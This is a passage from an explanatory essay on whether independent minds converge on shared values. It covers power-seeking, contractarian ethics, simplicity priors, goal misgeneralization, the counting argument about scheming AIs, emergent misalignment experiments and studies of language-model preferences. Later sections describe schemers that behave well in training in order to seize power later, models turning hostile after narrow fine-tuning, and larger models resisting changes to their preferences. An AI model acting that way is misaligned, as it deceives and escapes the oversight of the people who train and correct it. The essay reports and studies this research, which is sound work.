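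The exception is an agent who could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Any agent who maximizes expected utility would do at least as well with absolute power as in any other position, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Where many agents limit one another and seeking power has serious downsides, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting how they will behave.

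It is hard to derive a desire for power from scarcity, because the results are strongest for agents with almost no limits, and Minsky's argument is about agents with tight ones. Bostrom says that agents without easy ways to gather and use resources may often find it not worth the effort. A desire for power may also be weak. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, perhaps because it also cares a little about the people who live in them. It is safer to predict that agents will converge on methods that save time and materials, since the keeper and the spoiler both gain by reaching their goals with less effort.

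### Which minds a limited search would produce

Even if almost any combination of intelligence and values is possible, a limited search might produce only a few. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis concerns what is logically possible, not how easy it would be to give an agent a particular goal. The designers in Armstrong's examples all set out to build an agent with goal G, so the examples don't show what a search would find if nobody were aiming for G.

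Armstrong's draft also included a version of the thesis about what people know. He argued that until people know how AI systems will be built, they should treat almost any goal as possible. He expected that this version would mostly no longer hold just before the first AIs arrived, because by then people would know the designers' aims and the likely errors.

The theorems about power don't fill this gap, because they rely on counting possible values or drawing them at random. Thorstad asks us to imagine someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to this person's options, most ways of shuffling the values favor a crime. But the person is no more likely to have become a criminal, because the number of possible crimes doesn't affect how people acquire their values.

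He thinks the same is true of capable AI systems with reasonably good training. For example, he asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was superintelligent and aimed only to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research. This suggests that the values a model gets from training aren't random, though a model can give the right answer without holding the value behind it. The refusal also isn't evidence that independent reasoners would agree, because GPT-4o learned from human writing.

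This objection matters especially here because Minsky's argument, in its most defensible form, is also about what a search finds first. So the mere possibility of a mind that wants only burnt grain is no better evidence against convergence on values than the existence of a B-machine far down the list is against convergence on counting.

But one of the two reasons strangers might agree on a count doesn't apply to values, because checking the sacks can correct a wrong count but not the spoiler's wish. If independent reasoners do come to share values, it must be because the processes that produce minds reach some values sooner than others, or because agents with other values tend to disappear. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with both explanations.

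## The view that the same pressure also selects values

A grain-keeper who lived alone would need arithmetic but no rule about other people's grain. If it has neighbors and there isn't enough for everyone, it has to know what it may take and how to share what it produces with someone else. Minsky assumed that his aliens would want to cooperate, while other writers think scarcity would give them a reason to. Two other arguments for shared values don't depend on neighbors. One is that there may be facts about what to want, and the other is that goals favoring nobody in particular are simpler.

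### Rules for living beside strangers

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from self-interest in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Moore, in *Gauthier's Contractarian Morality*, quotes his claim that morality follows "from the non-moral premises of rational choice". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, such theories need some scarcity or competition, and people who can produce more together than apart. In these theories, moral rules are the terms on which those people would agree to cooperate.

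Suppose one keeper can grow 40 sacks alone and its neighbor 20, but together they can grow 100. Neither will accept less than it can grow alone, so the first keeper can hope for at most 80 sacks and the neighbor for at most 60. Gauthier originally measured a party's concession as the fraction of its possible gain that it gives up, and his rule was to make the largest concession as small as possible. If the keepers take 60 and 40 sacks, each gives up half of its possible gain. Any other division would make one of them give up more than half. In 2013 Gauthier replaced this rule with one that makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible, which gives the same division here.

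But other simple rules would also make cooperation worthwhile. The keepers could take 50 sacks each, or divide the harvest in proportion to what each can grow alone, which gives about 67 and 33. Both keepers do better under any of these rules than by working alone, so Gauthier's rule isn't an isolated structure. The economist Ken Binmore (2006) argues in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* that fairness norms evolved among our prehuman ancestors to pick one of infinitely many efficient equilibria. (In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior. An equilibrium is efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing.) Binmore's argument is a good reason to expect strangers to have some norm of fairness, but a weaker reason to expect them to have the same one.

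A rule about leaving each other alone may have fewer alternatives. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, points out that standard theories of bargaining start from what each party gets if the talks fail. Our keepers would then get 40 and 20 sacks, but only if the stronger one stays out of the other's barn. If the stronger keeper could raid the barn and end up with 50 sacks, leaving its neighbor with 5, it would get 72.5 sacks under Gauthier's rule and its neighbor would get 27.5. The philosopher John Rawls described outcomes like this as "to each according to his threat advantage".

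Critch's solution is to add boundaries to the theory. His examples include cell membranes, skin, fences, firewalls and national borders. If both parties can safely go home, they have a fixed starting point for the talks. The boundary may hold because it is physically strong or because a social convention protects it. Critch also suggests that agents might respect boundaries because they would have agreed to do so before knowing which side they would be on. Respecting boundaries is a simpler rule than most rules for dividing a harvest, but it doesn't determine where a boundary should run, so two keepers who draw water from the same stream would still have to settle that.

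Critch (2026), in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, extends this reasoning to strangers who never meet. He starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on how people coordinate without communicating. Two people who have to find each other in Paris without phones will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each expects the other to expect them there. Critch imagines asking members of every kind of successful civilization whether stealing is good or bad, when all of them know that they are trying to give the most common answer.

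Critch expects the respondents to choose "bad", because anyone with plans and resources needs to know what they will control tomorrow, and stealing makes that uncertain. This argument is short and general, whereas a case for "stealing is good" needs special circumstances. Each respondent can see this difference and expect the others to see it, so even a slight advantage for "bad" grows. A civilization that steals only from outsiders could still work out the answer, because the same argument applies between groups. Critch makes a similar case for trade that benefits both sides.

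This is close to Minsky's sparseness principle applied to ethics, because it relies on a useful rule that has no equally simple rival. But Critch doesn't claim that everyone would hold the value, since beings could recognize the common answer without endorsing it or acting on it. He recalls that in communities where he grew up, "bad" was the obvious answer to whether premarital sex was good or bad, although most people were having it. He also accepts that his definition of stealing, which includes the disruption stealing causes, already contains much of the conclusion.

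A commenter on Critch's essay described a civilization of countless agents serving one central superintelligence. The superintelligence stops its agents and takes back their resources whenever that is efficient, much as a programmer does with AI coding agents today. Such a civilization might think stealing was good, or never consider the matter. Critch asked in reply how often the programmer steps in, because a part that someone constantly redirects may not count as a separate agent. That reply may save his definition, but it narrows his argument to reasoners with separate aims who can't easily merge or overpower one another, since they are the ones who find rules against stealing useful.

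### Neighbors without power

Agents may follow useful rules like these only as a means to other goals. *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality* describes cooperation and ethics as "stable attractors", meaning that agents tend to move toward them and stay there. But the reasons it gives an agent for being ethical are to get help, prevent interference and achieve its own goals. An agent with only these reasons has no cause to spare the grain of a neighbor who can neither help nor interfere.

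The same problem affects Gauthier's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that, on this view, treating truly powerless people as equals is irrational because it brings no mutual advantage. The theory may therefore leave out animals and some severely disabled people. One proposed solution is to protect them through the interests of people who do have power. Suppose Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she also accepts duties toward his dog, Rosko. Rosko is then protected, but only because someone with bargaining power happens to care about him.

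Shared rules also don't require shared aims. The keeper, who wants full barns, and the spoiler, who wants empty ones, could sign a treaty to stay off each other's land and keep it perfectly. They would still want opposite things, and if one became strong enough to ignore the treaty, its own aims would give it no reason to comply.

### How a useful habit becomes a final value

However, agents who treat honesty only as a tool may have trouble getting its benefits. The philosopher Jean Hampton objected that whatever prevents self-interested people from cooperating before they make an agreement will also prevent them from keeping it. Gauthier answered that such people do better if they become people who keep agreements, at least with others who also keep them.

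For example, suppose strangers meet for a single trade. A fair trade earns each of them two sacks. If one cheats, the cheat gains three and the victim loses one. Half the traders are cheats, who earn nothing from one another. The other half always keep agreements, but trade only with people who seem honest, and two honest traders recognize each other 80 percent of the time. If honest traders mistake a cheat for honest 20 percent of the time, they average 0.7 sacks per meeting (0.5 × 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 1) and cheats average 0.3 (0.5 × 0.2 × 3). If cheats fool them half the time, cheats do better, averaging 0.75 sacks to the honest traders' 0.55.

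Honesty therefore benefits a trader in this example only if it is hard to fake. A trader who reconsidered honesty before every deal would cheat whenever cheating was profitable, and others who could detect this would refuse to trade. Traders who have stopped asking whether honesty is useful do better. So selection could favor a disposition because it is useful, even though the agents who have it no longer treat it as a means to an end.

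Evolution has produced many dispositions that persist even when they do no good. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick much bigger than itself, because feeding whatever begs in the nest usually helps the bird's own young. We can't be sure what a warbler wants, but human cases are clearer, because people can know that the original benefit is missing and not mind. Adoptive parents know that their child doesn't carry their genes, and they love the child anyway. They want the child to do well for its own sake, so the child's welfare is a final value for them.

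Limits on time and memory make this more likely. No animal can calculate how each meal will affect its number of descendants, so animals evolved to feel hunger instead. A liking for sharing may have evolved in a similar way. Binmore (2007) argues in *The Origins of Fair Play* that animals who share food insure themselves against going hungry. An animal that simply liked to share with its companions would get this insurance without having to understand it.

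Binmore's theory assumes that people care only about themselves. Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, objects that this forces Binmore to assume that hunter-gatherers watched one another closely enough to enforce cooperation. That makes it hard to explain why they evolved intuitions about justice, presumably because close watching would have kept them honest without them. A sincere attachment to fairness would have done more to sustain cooperation if they often failed to catch cheats.

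But selection might equally favor a value with an exception for the weak. "Don't rob anyone" is shorter than "don't rob anyone who can hit back", and easier to follow, because it doesn't require judging a stranger's strength. But if judging each stranger takes effort worth a tenth of a sack, and robbing a helpless one brings in two sacks, the exception is an advantage whenever more than one stranger in 20 is helpless. Humans often deal with animals that can't hit back, and have kept many of them in pens for food. So selection can produce real concern for others, but that concern may extend mainly to those who once had some power to help or harm.

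It's also uncertain how firmly a useful disposition takes hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics have often questioned Gauthier's assumption that people who become disposed to cooperate stop being disposed to cheat. And an engineer could build a machine that respected others only while they were strong, even if evolution rarely produced such a creature.

### Facts about what to want

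Reasoners might also come to share values because there are truths about values to discover. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, lists this as one possibility in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* (2014). In this scenario, there are facts about what everyone should want, just as there are facts about which decision theory to use. Species that build intergalactic civilizations tend to discover both kinds of fact, so most intelligent beings have similar preferences. Agents with arbitrary goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible, still appear occasionally, but they either remain a minor presence or are taken over by more sophisticated minds.

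Dai lists this view as one of six he finds plausible, but he doesn't endorse it. The table gives all six and what each would imply for reasoners who have never met.

| What may be true | Would strangers share final values? |
|---|---|
| There are facts about what to want, and most advanced beings discover and follow them | Mostly |
| There are such facts, but they motivate only part of each mind | Partly, alongside values of their own |
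| The only facts are about how to turn emotions, drives and conflicting wishes into consistent preferences | Perhaps, if they start with similar drives |
| There are no facts of either kind, but each individual's reflection settles on one result | Only by coincidence or because their minds are alike |
| Reflection can lead the same individual to different results, depending on accidents such as a cup of coffee | Even two copies of one person might not |
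| There are no facts about what is rational either | No reason to expect it |

Dai's first alternative doesn't cover beings who merge their preferences through a bargain, though the two cases can be hard to tell apart in practice. *How does one tell apart results in ethics and decision theory* (2025) describes two hypothetical AIs, Angel-4 and DeepSaint-2, that both decide against occupying many star systems, for different reasons. Angel-4's reason might be acausal trade, a kind of bargain between agents who can't communicate but can work out what the others would do. An observer who saw only the unoccupied star systems could not tell whether an AI was keeping a bargain or had no wish to expand.

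The main difficulty is explaining how a fact about what to want could motivate an agent that didn't already care. Suppose someone proves to the spoiler that full barns are good. The proof doesn't change the chances that the barn will be full or empty, so leaving the barn open is still the better choice by the spoiler's own utility function. If the spoiler already wanted to do whatever was good, the proof would change its plans, but only by showing it how to get something it wanted. Otherwise, the proof could change its plans only by changing its utility function. Some minds may respond to proofs that way, but a designer could build one that didn't.

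Refusing to call the spoiler rational until it sealed the barn would not make it seal the barn. One commenter on Dai's post argued that certain facts motivate us because of how our own minds work, and that people who believe those facts would motivate every possible mind mistakenly attribute this power to the facts themselves.

The comparison with decision theory doesn't remove the difficulty. A bad decision method, like a miscount, gives an agent less of what it wants, but the spoiler's values don't give the spoiler less of what it wants. There may also be no single best decision theory. Another commenter on Dai's post cites Joar Skalse's argument that for any decision theory, someone can construct a problem in which another theory does better.

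It is also unclear how evolution would have led anyone to the moral facts. One commenter argued that it leads creatures to them the same way it leads them to physical facts. Evolution favors animals that get physical facts right because mistakes can kill them. An animal that is wrong about where a cliff ends, for example, may fall off it. For moral facts to work like this, creatures that ignored them would have to die sooner or leave fewer young. If they did, those differences in survival and reproduction would explain why the remaining creatures had the right values, and the moral facts would add nothing to the explanation.

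Dai's third alternative avoids some of these problems, because it concerns agents who haven't worked out what they want. The keeper whose preferences among wheat, barley and rye ran in a circle is one example. It can become consistent by dropping any one of these preferences, and the one it drops determines its favorite grain. The standard conditions for consistency don't determine which one it should drop. If one repair were correct, the keeper would have a reason to look for it, because it already wants to stop losing grain in circular trades. Many evolved minds may be in this position, since they have separate drives that can conflict. But two keepers with different drives could both follow the correct procedure and still end up wanting different things.

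A commenter added another possibility to Dai's list, which fits the question about limited reasoners better. Most intelligent beings might have similar preferences because the processes that produce such beings work under similar constraints. This could be true even if there were no moral facts, so the spoiler's indifference doesn't count against it. The commenter thought that someone who knew which preferences were typical could build an agent with unusual ones, but probably wouldn't want to. That seems too confident, since people build chess programs that share none of their preferences, if the programs have any. The commenter also didn't list the typical preferences, so there is little to test yet.

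### Impartiality as a shorter rule

Many moral philosophers hold that the right moral rules don't refer to particular individuals. Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, for instance, tells people to act only on rules that they could want everyone to follow. According to *Xenology*, a book about extraterrestrial life, the legal scholar Ernst Fasan based rules for dealing with aliens on this imperative. *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* argues that people who already care about the welfare of cows, octopuses and shrimp would find it hard to exclude advanced aliens without "planetism", or favoring life from their own planet.

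Program length may connect this idea to Minsky's argument. Describing the goal "this particular person doesn't go hungry" takes about 33 bits just to pick out one person from eight billion. The impartial goal "nobody goes hungry" doesn't need those bits. If the two descriptions are otherwise equally long, a simplicity prior applied to goals would give the impartial one more than eight billion times as much weight, and a search that began with the shortest goals would reach it much sooner.

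However, there are eight billion goals that each favor one person. Their combined weight is about the same as the impartial goal's, so an agent drawn at random from these goals would be about as likely to favor one person as to be impartial. The advantage in search time may also disappear. A program that checks whether eight billion people are hungry takes eight billion times as long as one that checks a single person, which adds 33 to its score under Levin's Kt, the measure that also counts running time. Not having to name a person lowers the score by the same amount. A reasoner could save time by checking only a sample of people, but it would need a way to choose the sample.

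An agent also needs very little information to refer to itself. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* defines the complexity of one thing given another as the length of the shortest program that produces the first when it receives the second as an extra input. An outside observer needs 33 bits to pick one keeper out of the whole population, but the keeper needs almost none to pick out itself, because it receives its own hunger signals without any search. "Keep this signal low" is a very short goal for an agent that already has the signal. "Nobody goes hungry" also requires an account of what hunger is and who can feel it.

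The difference shrinks once the keeper has learned to predict its neighbors. A keeper who trades with hungry people benefits from a general concept of hunger, and can then use it in a goal without adding much complexity. "Less hunger anywhere" might be about as short as "less hunger for me". So simplicity could make concern for others easy for social reasoners to arrive at, but it wouldn't make them prefer that concern.

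Reasoners would also disagree about whom an impartial rule covers. *Xenology* objects that Kant divides creatures into rational and not rational, when there may be several levels of intelligence above the human one. It also says that members of a hive species, whose genes fix their behavior, could not recognize any morality of individual conduct. They might have little use for a rule about treating individuals equally.

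Even perfectly impartial agents could want opposite things. The keeper could decide that every barn should be full and the spoiler that every barn should be empty, so they would disagree about all barns instead of just one. Neither goal refers to a particular person, place or time, and their descriptions are about the same length.

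## Whether a preference for simplicity picks out particular goals

The keeper's goal and the spoiler's have descriptions of about the same length, as do any goal and its opposite. We can reverse a goal by running the program that computes its utility function and putting a minus sign in front of the result. This adds a few bits, c, and the number is the same for every goal. A second minus sign restores the original, so the shortest programs for a goal and its opposite differ by at most c bits. If c is five, a simplicity prior gives neither goal more than 32 times the other's weight, whether the goal takes 50 bits to describe or 50 million.

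A factor of 32 could still decide which goal a searcher reaches first, but it doesn't consistently favor a goal over its opposite. "Full" is shorter than "empty" in a language that counts sacks, but longer in one that counts vacant spaces. Reversing a goal may not even lengthen the program, because picking the action with the lowest score takes no more code than picking the one with the highest.

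A reversed count, which removes a stroke whenever a sack comes in, is also about as simple as one that adds a stroke. But a keeper who relied on it would think a full store was empty, and would discover the mistake when using the store. If the keeper also read fewer strokes as more sacks, the count would be right, but it would just be ordinary counting in a different notation. The spoiler's goal is neither a mistake of this kind nor a change of notation, because nothing found in the barn can prove it wrong and it makes the spoiler act differently from the keeper.

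### Guessing goals from behavior

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses reversal to show how little an observer can learn about someone's goals. Engineers would like machines to work out what people want by watching them. Because people make mistakes, the machine has to work out both the person's reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and their planner, which is the process, including any biases, that turns those scores into behavior.

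Suppose a keeper seals its barn every night except after feasts, when it leaves the door open and loses grain. At least five explanations fit this behavior.

| Explanation | What the keeper wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbors' | To save grain | Sensibly, except after feasts |
| The neighbors', reversed | To lose grain | Against its own wishes, except after feasts |
| Perfect planner | To do exactly what it does each night | Always takes the best action |
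| Reversed planner | To do anything else | Always takes the worst action |
| Indifferent planner | Nothing | Follows a fixed routine |

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict everything the keeper will do, so more watching can't help. They then ask whether a preference for simplicity would favor the neighbors' explanation.

A preference for simplicity doesn't pick out particular goals, because explanations that assign different goals to the same behavior can be about equally short. Each explanation combines a planner with a reward function to produce the behavior, so it must contain enough information to generate that behavior. If the shortest program for the behavior has K bits, no explanation can be much shorter than K bits. The perfect planner, which takes whichever action scores highest, comes close to this minimum. Its reward function runs the K-bit program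 and gives 1 to the action the program names and 0 to all others. Negating the reward and making the planner take the lowest-scoring action gives the reversed planner, which is barely longer. The indifferent planner runs the K-bit program itself and ignores the reward, which is always zero.

The neighbors' explanation is probably longer, because it has to separate the keeper's mistakes from the keeper's wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this and support it with studies of human bias. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include the size of the bias for each good. Even if the neighbors' explanation were the shortest, its reversed version would be only a few bits longer.

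Counting running time as well as program length, as Levin's Kt does, doesn't rule out the odd explanations either. They stay close to the minimum complexity, provided that the planner can read the reward function's code. Like other results about program length, the theorem depends on the choice of programming language. It covers only languages in which steps like adding a minus sign take little code.

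An observer therefore needs extra premises, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions because they can't be learned from observation. A common one is that people usually choose well and make mistakes at random. This rules out the reversed planner, but it leads the observer to misread systematic mistakes like the keeper's.

Looking inside the agent may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If we could read Alice's algorithm, we might see whether it calls when her chance of winning is above or below half. But we would need to know which part of the algorithm represents that chance,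 which is hard to establish in a brain.

The theorem concerns only what an observer can infer, so it doesn't show that independent reasoners have different values. But it limits what could count as evidence that they share values. Richens and Everitt's observer could recover a keeper's beliefs about rain from its choices only because the observer already knew the payoffs. Someone who knows neither the beliefs nor the payoffs can infer much less. Humans often agree about what other humans want, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Two species with no common ancestor might not share those assumptions.

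### How long a description human values need

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that human values are complex, with many separate parts, and that a goal missing one of them could lead to a future people would find worthless. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges quotes a passage that applies this idea to a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function. According to the passage, it would do nothing we consider worthwhile with the galaxy, because it is unlikely to want, by chance, a diverse civilization of beings with interesting lives. Armstrong and Mindermann say Minsky also argued that human values are complex, citing his 1984 afterword to a novel.

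If Yudkowsky is right, other reasoners are very unlikely to arrive at human values by trying simple goals first, because even a goal that takes 1,000 bits to describe comes after an astronomical number of shorter ones. These reasoners might still converge on some simpler value, but people might not care for it.

One reply is that the length of a goal's description depends on what the learner already knows. A system that has learned to predict human writing already has a detailed model of what people praise and regret, so "what these people would approve of" might be a short description for it. Gyges makes the related point that every AI method that currently works needs huge amounts of data. Developers would have to exclude all of language from that data to build a capable system that had learned little about human values.

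This is a good reply about machines that people train, but it doesn't apply to a species that has never met us. A model of people also makes human values easy to describe without giving the learner a reason to adopt them. "What these people would hate" is as short a description as "what these people would approve of", and a model of people includes cruel people. "What people approve of" could mean what they say, what they do, or what they would say after more thought, and these variants are about equally short to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions changes people's reports of their own values. So human values don't look like an isolated structure, even to a learner that knows humans well.

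### Goals that fit the same training

A preference for simplicity can still select among goals if something else has already eliminated most of them. In reinforcement learning, a designer rewards a program for certain results, and training adjusts the program to get more reward. This tests goals somewhat as using a count of sacks tests the count, because a program that pursues the opposite of the rewarded goal does badly.

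However, several goals may pass the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on video games with computer-generated levels. In one game, agents were rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged the obstacles skillfully but ran to the right-hand end instead of collecting it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes this from ordinary incompetence and points out that giving such an agent a better model of its surroundings could make things worse by helping it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

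"Go right" is a simpler rule than "find the coin", which seems to explain why agents learned it. When the coin was put in a random place in just a couple of percent of the training episodes, the agents learned to go for the coin instead. Countless strange rules would also have fitted both the ordinary levels and the few altered ones, but going for the coin was presumably simpler than those rules. Simplicity therefore seems to have helped determine which goal the agents learned in both cases, from among the goals that fitted the training levels.

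*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why including a few unusual levels in training may not correct an agent's goal. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in only one level in 1,000. An agent that always runs right still collects 99.9 percent of the coins, so training that accepts any result within 1 percent of the best won't correct it. The paper proves that this can happen whenever training aims at a good average. It can't happen if training minimizes the agent's largest expected shortfall, because an agent that always runs right misses the coin in the unusual level. In simple grid worlds, existing methods based on this idea resisted the problem better than standard training, though they didn't always find the ideal policy.

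These agents had no human text to learn from, so they are better evidence about independent minds than language models are. But people designed the games and decided what to reward. A grain-keeper's reward signals come from its evolutionary history, and two species would converge on the same goal only if the same simple rule survived in both histories.

### Whether counting goals shows anything

Some researchers worry about schemers, AIs that know they are being tested and behave well in training so that they can gain power later and pursue some other goal. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) sets out a counting argument for expecting them. A schemer could get high reward with almost any long-term goal, whereas an honest system needs a fairly specific one. There are therefore more possible schemers, so training seems likely to produce one.

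Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn to add. They describe a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible sums of two four-digit numbers. The number of functions that get those 992 sums right has about 430 million digits, and almost all of them get nearly every other sum wrong. Yet the network learned to answer problems that weren't in its training data. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't treat every possibility as equally likely just because we don't know which one training will produce.

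Critics answered that the essay should have counted programs instead of functions. As in Standish's argument about observers, a short rule fixes only a few bits of a program and leaves the rest free, so far more programs contain a short rule than a long one. Programs containing the simple rule for addition therefore far outnumber those containing a list of arbitrary answers. In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin" for this reason.

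The corrected count doesn't settle which goals a network will learn. *Scheming AIs* warns against confusing the simplicity of a whole set of goals with the simplicity of one goal in it. Even if most schemers' goals were complicated, training might easily produce a schemer with the simplest of them. Belrose and Pope object that "simple" is too vague here. If it means "short in a language that gives short codes to likely things", then calling schemers simple assumes that they are likely. They also argue that networks favor functions whose outputs change gradually, while a schemer has to change its behavior suddenly when it sees a chance to escape.

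The disagreement depends mainly on how much the learner understands about its situation. Byrnes argues that a sufficiently capable system could have any goal and still give the right answers in training, because doing so would serve that goal, so training would no longer eliminate goals. The coin-collecting agents couldn't reason this way, so their success with a few moved coins doesn't answer his argument. He does accept that counting is negligible evidence if there are other reasons to think that systems won't scheme. He also accepts that limits on running time count against deception, because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its story, though he thinks this effect might be tiny.

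Belrose and Pope's deeper objection is that a network may not contain a separate goal. It may have learned many habits for different situations, which observers then sum up as a goal. If so, the goal may have no definite length, just as the keeper's nightly routine didn't determine what it wanted.

This dispute gives little support to either side on shared values. If we weight goals by simplicity, a goal and its opposite again get nearly equal weight, and nobody yet understands a network's "language" well enough to say which goals have short descriptions in it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that people who expect trained AIs to have alien preferences offer no theory that data could refute. Experiments on language models have since tested some narrower claims about what training produces.

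### From bad advice to a bad character

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, training it further on a small set of examples, to write insecure computer code. The model began giving harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which Betley and colleagues presented nearly the same code as material for a security course. Most of the effect disappeared, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

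The effect occurs in other subjects too. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on medicine, finance or sports. The models were asked 168 questions from outside those subjects, eight times each. Their answers were misaligned 26.8 percent of the time for medicine, 34.5 percent for finance and 27.3 percent for sports.

Simplicity may explain why a model fine-tuned on bad financial advice starts giving bad advice on other subjects. The training examples fit both the rule "give bad advice" and the rule "give bad advice about money but good advice about everything else", and the second rule is longer because it contains an exception. But the model already gave good advice before fine-tuning, so the narrow rule might seem the smaller change. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Soligo and colleagues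 compared the two solutions for efficiency and stability earlier that year and found the general one much easier to achieve.

Zhang and colleagues then searched for the narrow solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters, on risky financial advice, and varied how the size of the training steps rose and fell. They looked for pairs of runs in which one model had learned the financial examples at least as well as the other but behaved better elsewhere. The largest difference was small and shrank as they asked the models more questions. This suggests that ordinary training doesn't easily find the narrow solution. It doesn't show that the solution is hard to reach by every method, because all the runs may have reached the same solution as each other.

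The general rule may also be short only because the model has already learned it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning and were common to four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) had already reported that one feature, labeled a "toxic persona", was especially effective at producing broad misalignment.

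In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) asked where such features come from. Strengthening single features in four open models produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. So the model has a short description of a bad character because people have written about bad characters for centuries. A reasoner from a species that told no such stories might find the narrow rule shorter.

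The effects of training in the other direction seem to spread too. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned models on 200 dry economics questions. Models trained on left-leaning answers expressed left-wing views on quite different subjects, and those trained on right-leaning answers expressed right-wing views. Qureshi, introducing an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, reports that narrow training in good behavior may lead to broadly good behavior. If these results hold up, simplicity helps determine how far a disposition spreads, while the examples determine its direction. We would expect this from the argument about minus signs.

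Part of the effect in all of these experiments may be that fine-tuning makes a model forget its earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had written on a website, and even the most popular answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most unpopular ones. Broad generalization also isn't automatic. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that behavior spreads less when a model learns it while playing a character far from its usual one.

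The measurements are also fragile. OpenAI's researchers found that a little harmless data could reverse the misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found an equally quick recovery, but traced most of it to differences in answer length. After correcting for length, the researchers could repeatedly switch the models between good and bad behavior. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the reported rates change substantially with the judge and the threshold, and that the reason the effects of narrow training spread so widely "remains contested".

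### Preferences that grow more alike

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that capable systems develop the same preferences. The researchers gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which one each model preferred. They presented each pair in both orders because models sometimes favor whichever option comes first.

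From these choices they estimated a utility function for each model. They treated each outcome's utility as a bell curve instead of a fixed number, to allow for inconsistent answers. If two outcomes' average utilities differ by 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 84 percent of the time. These functions fitted larger models' choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle like the keeper's preferences among wheat, barley and rye.

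Mazeika and colleagues then compared the models' utilities, using a measure of similarity that is 1 when two lists of utilities are proportional and −1 when they are exact opposites. The keeper's and the spoiler's utilities would score −1 if we set the average utility to zero. More capable models had more similar utilities, even across different model families. Larger models were also less willing to have their preferences changed, which resembles Bostrom's prediction that agents will try to keep their goals.

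Developers presumably didn't intend some of the shared preferences. Under GPT-4o's preferences, for instance, one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. So deliberate training probably doesn't explain everything the models have in common.

Later work raised doubts about whether these choices reveal anything a model wants. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models and could predict 94.4 percent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome an entry was written for preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable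 from chance.

The models could have done better work. When the prompt urged them to make an effort, judges preferred the result 76.8 percent of the time. The models also did worse work when the outcome was harmful than when there was none, so they didn't ignore consequences altogether. A person might prefer one charity to another and still write equally well for both. But a final value should affect what an agent does to get it, and these rankings had no detectable effect on the quality of the work.

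Numerical answers are less consistent than simple choices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. Someone who would pay 50 dollars for one item and 30 for another should pay 20 to exchange the second for the first. No single utility function could reproduce the models' answers. The results show that a model can rank options consistently in one format and give inconsistent values in another, but they don't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues, because the models were judging other people's preferences.

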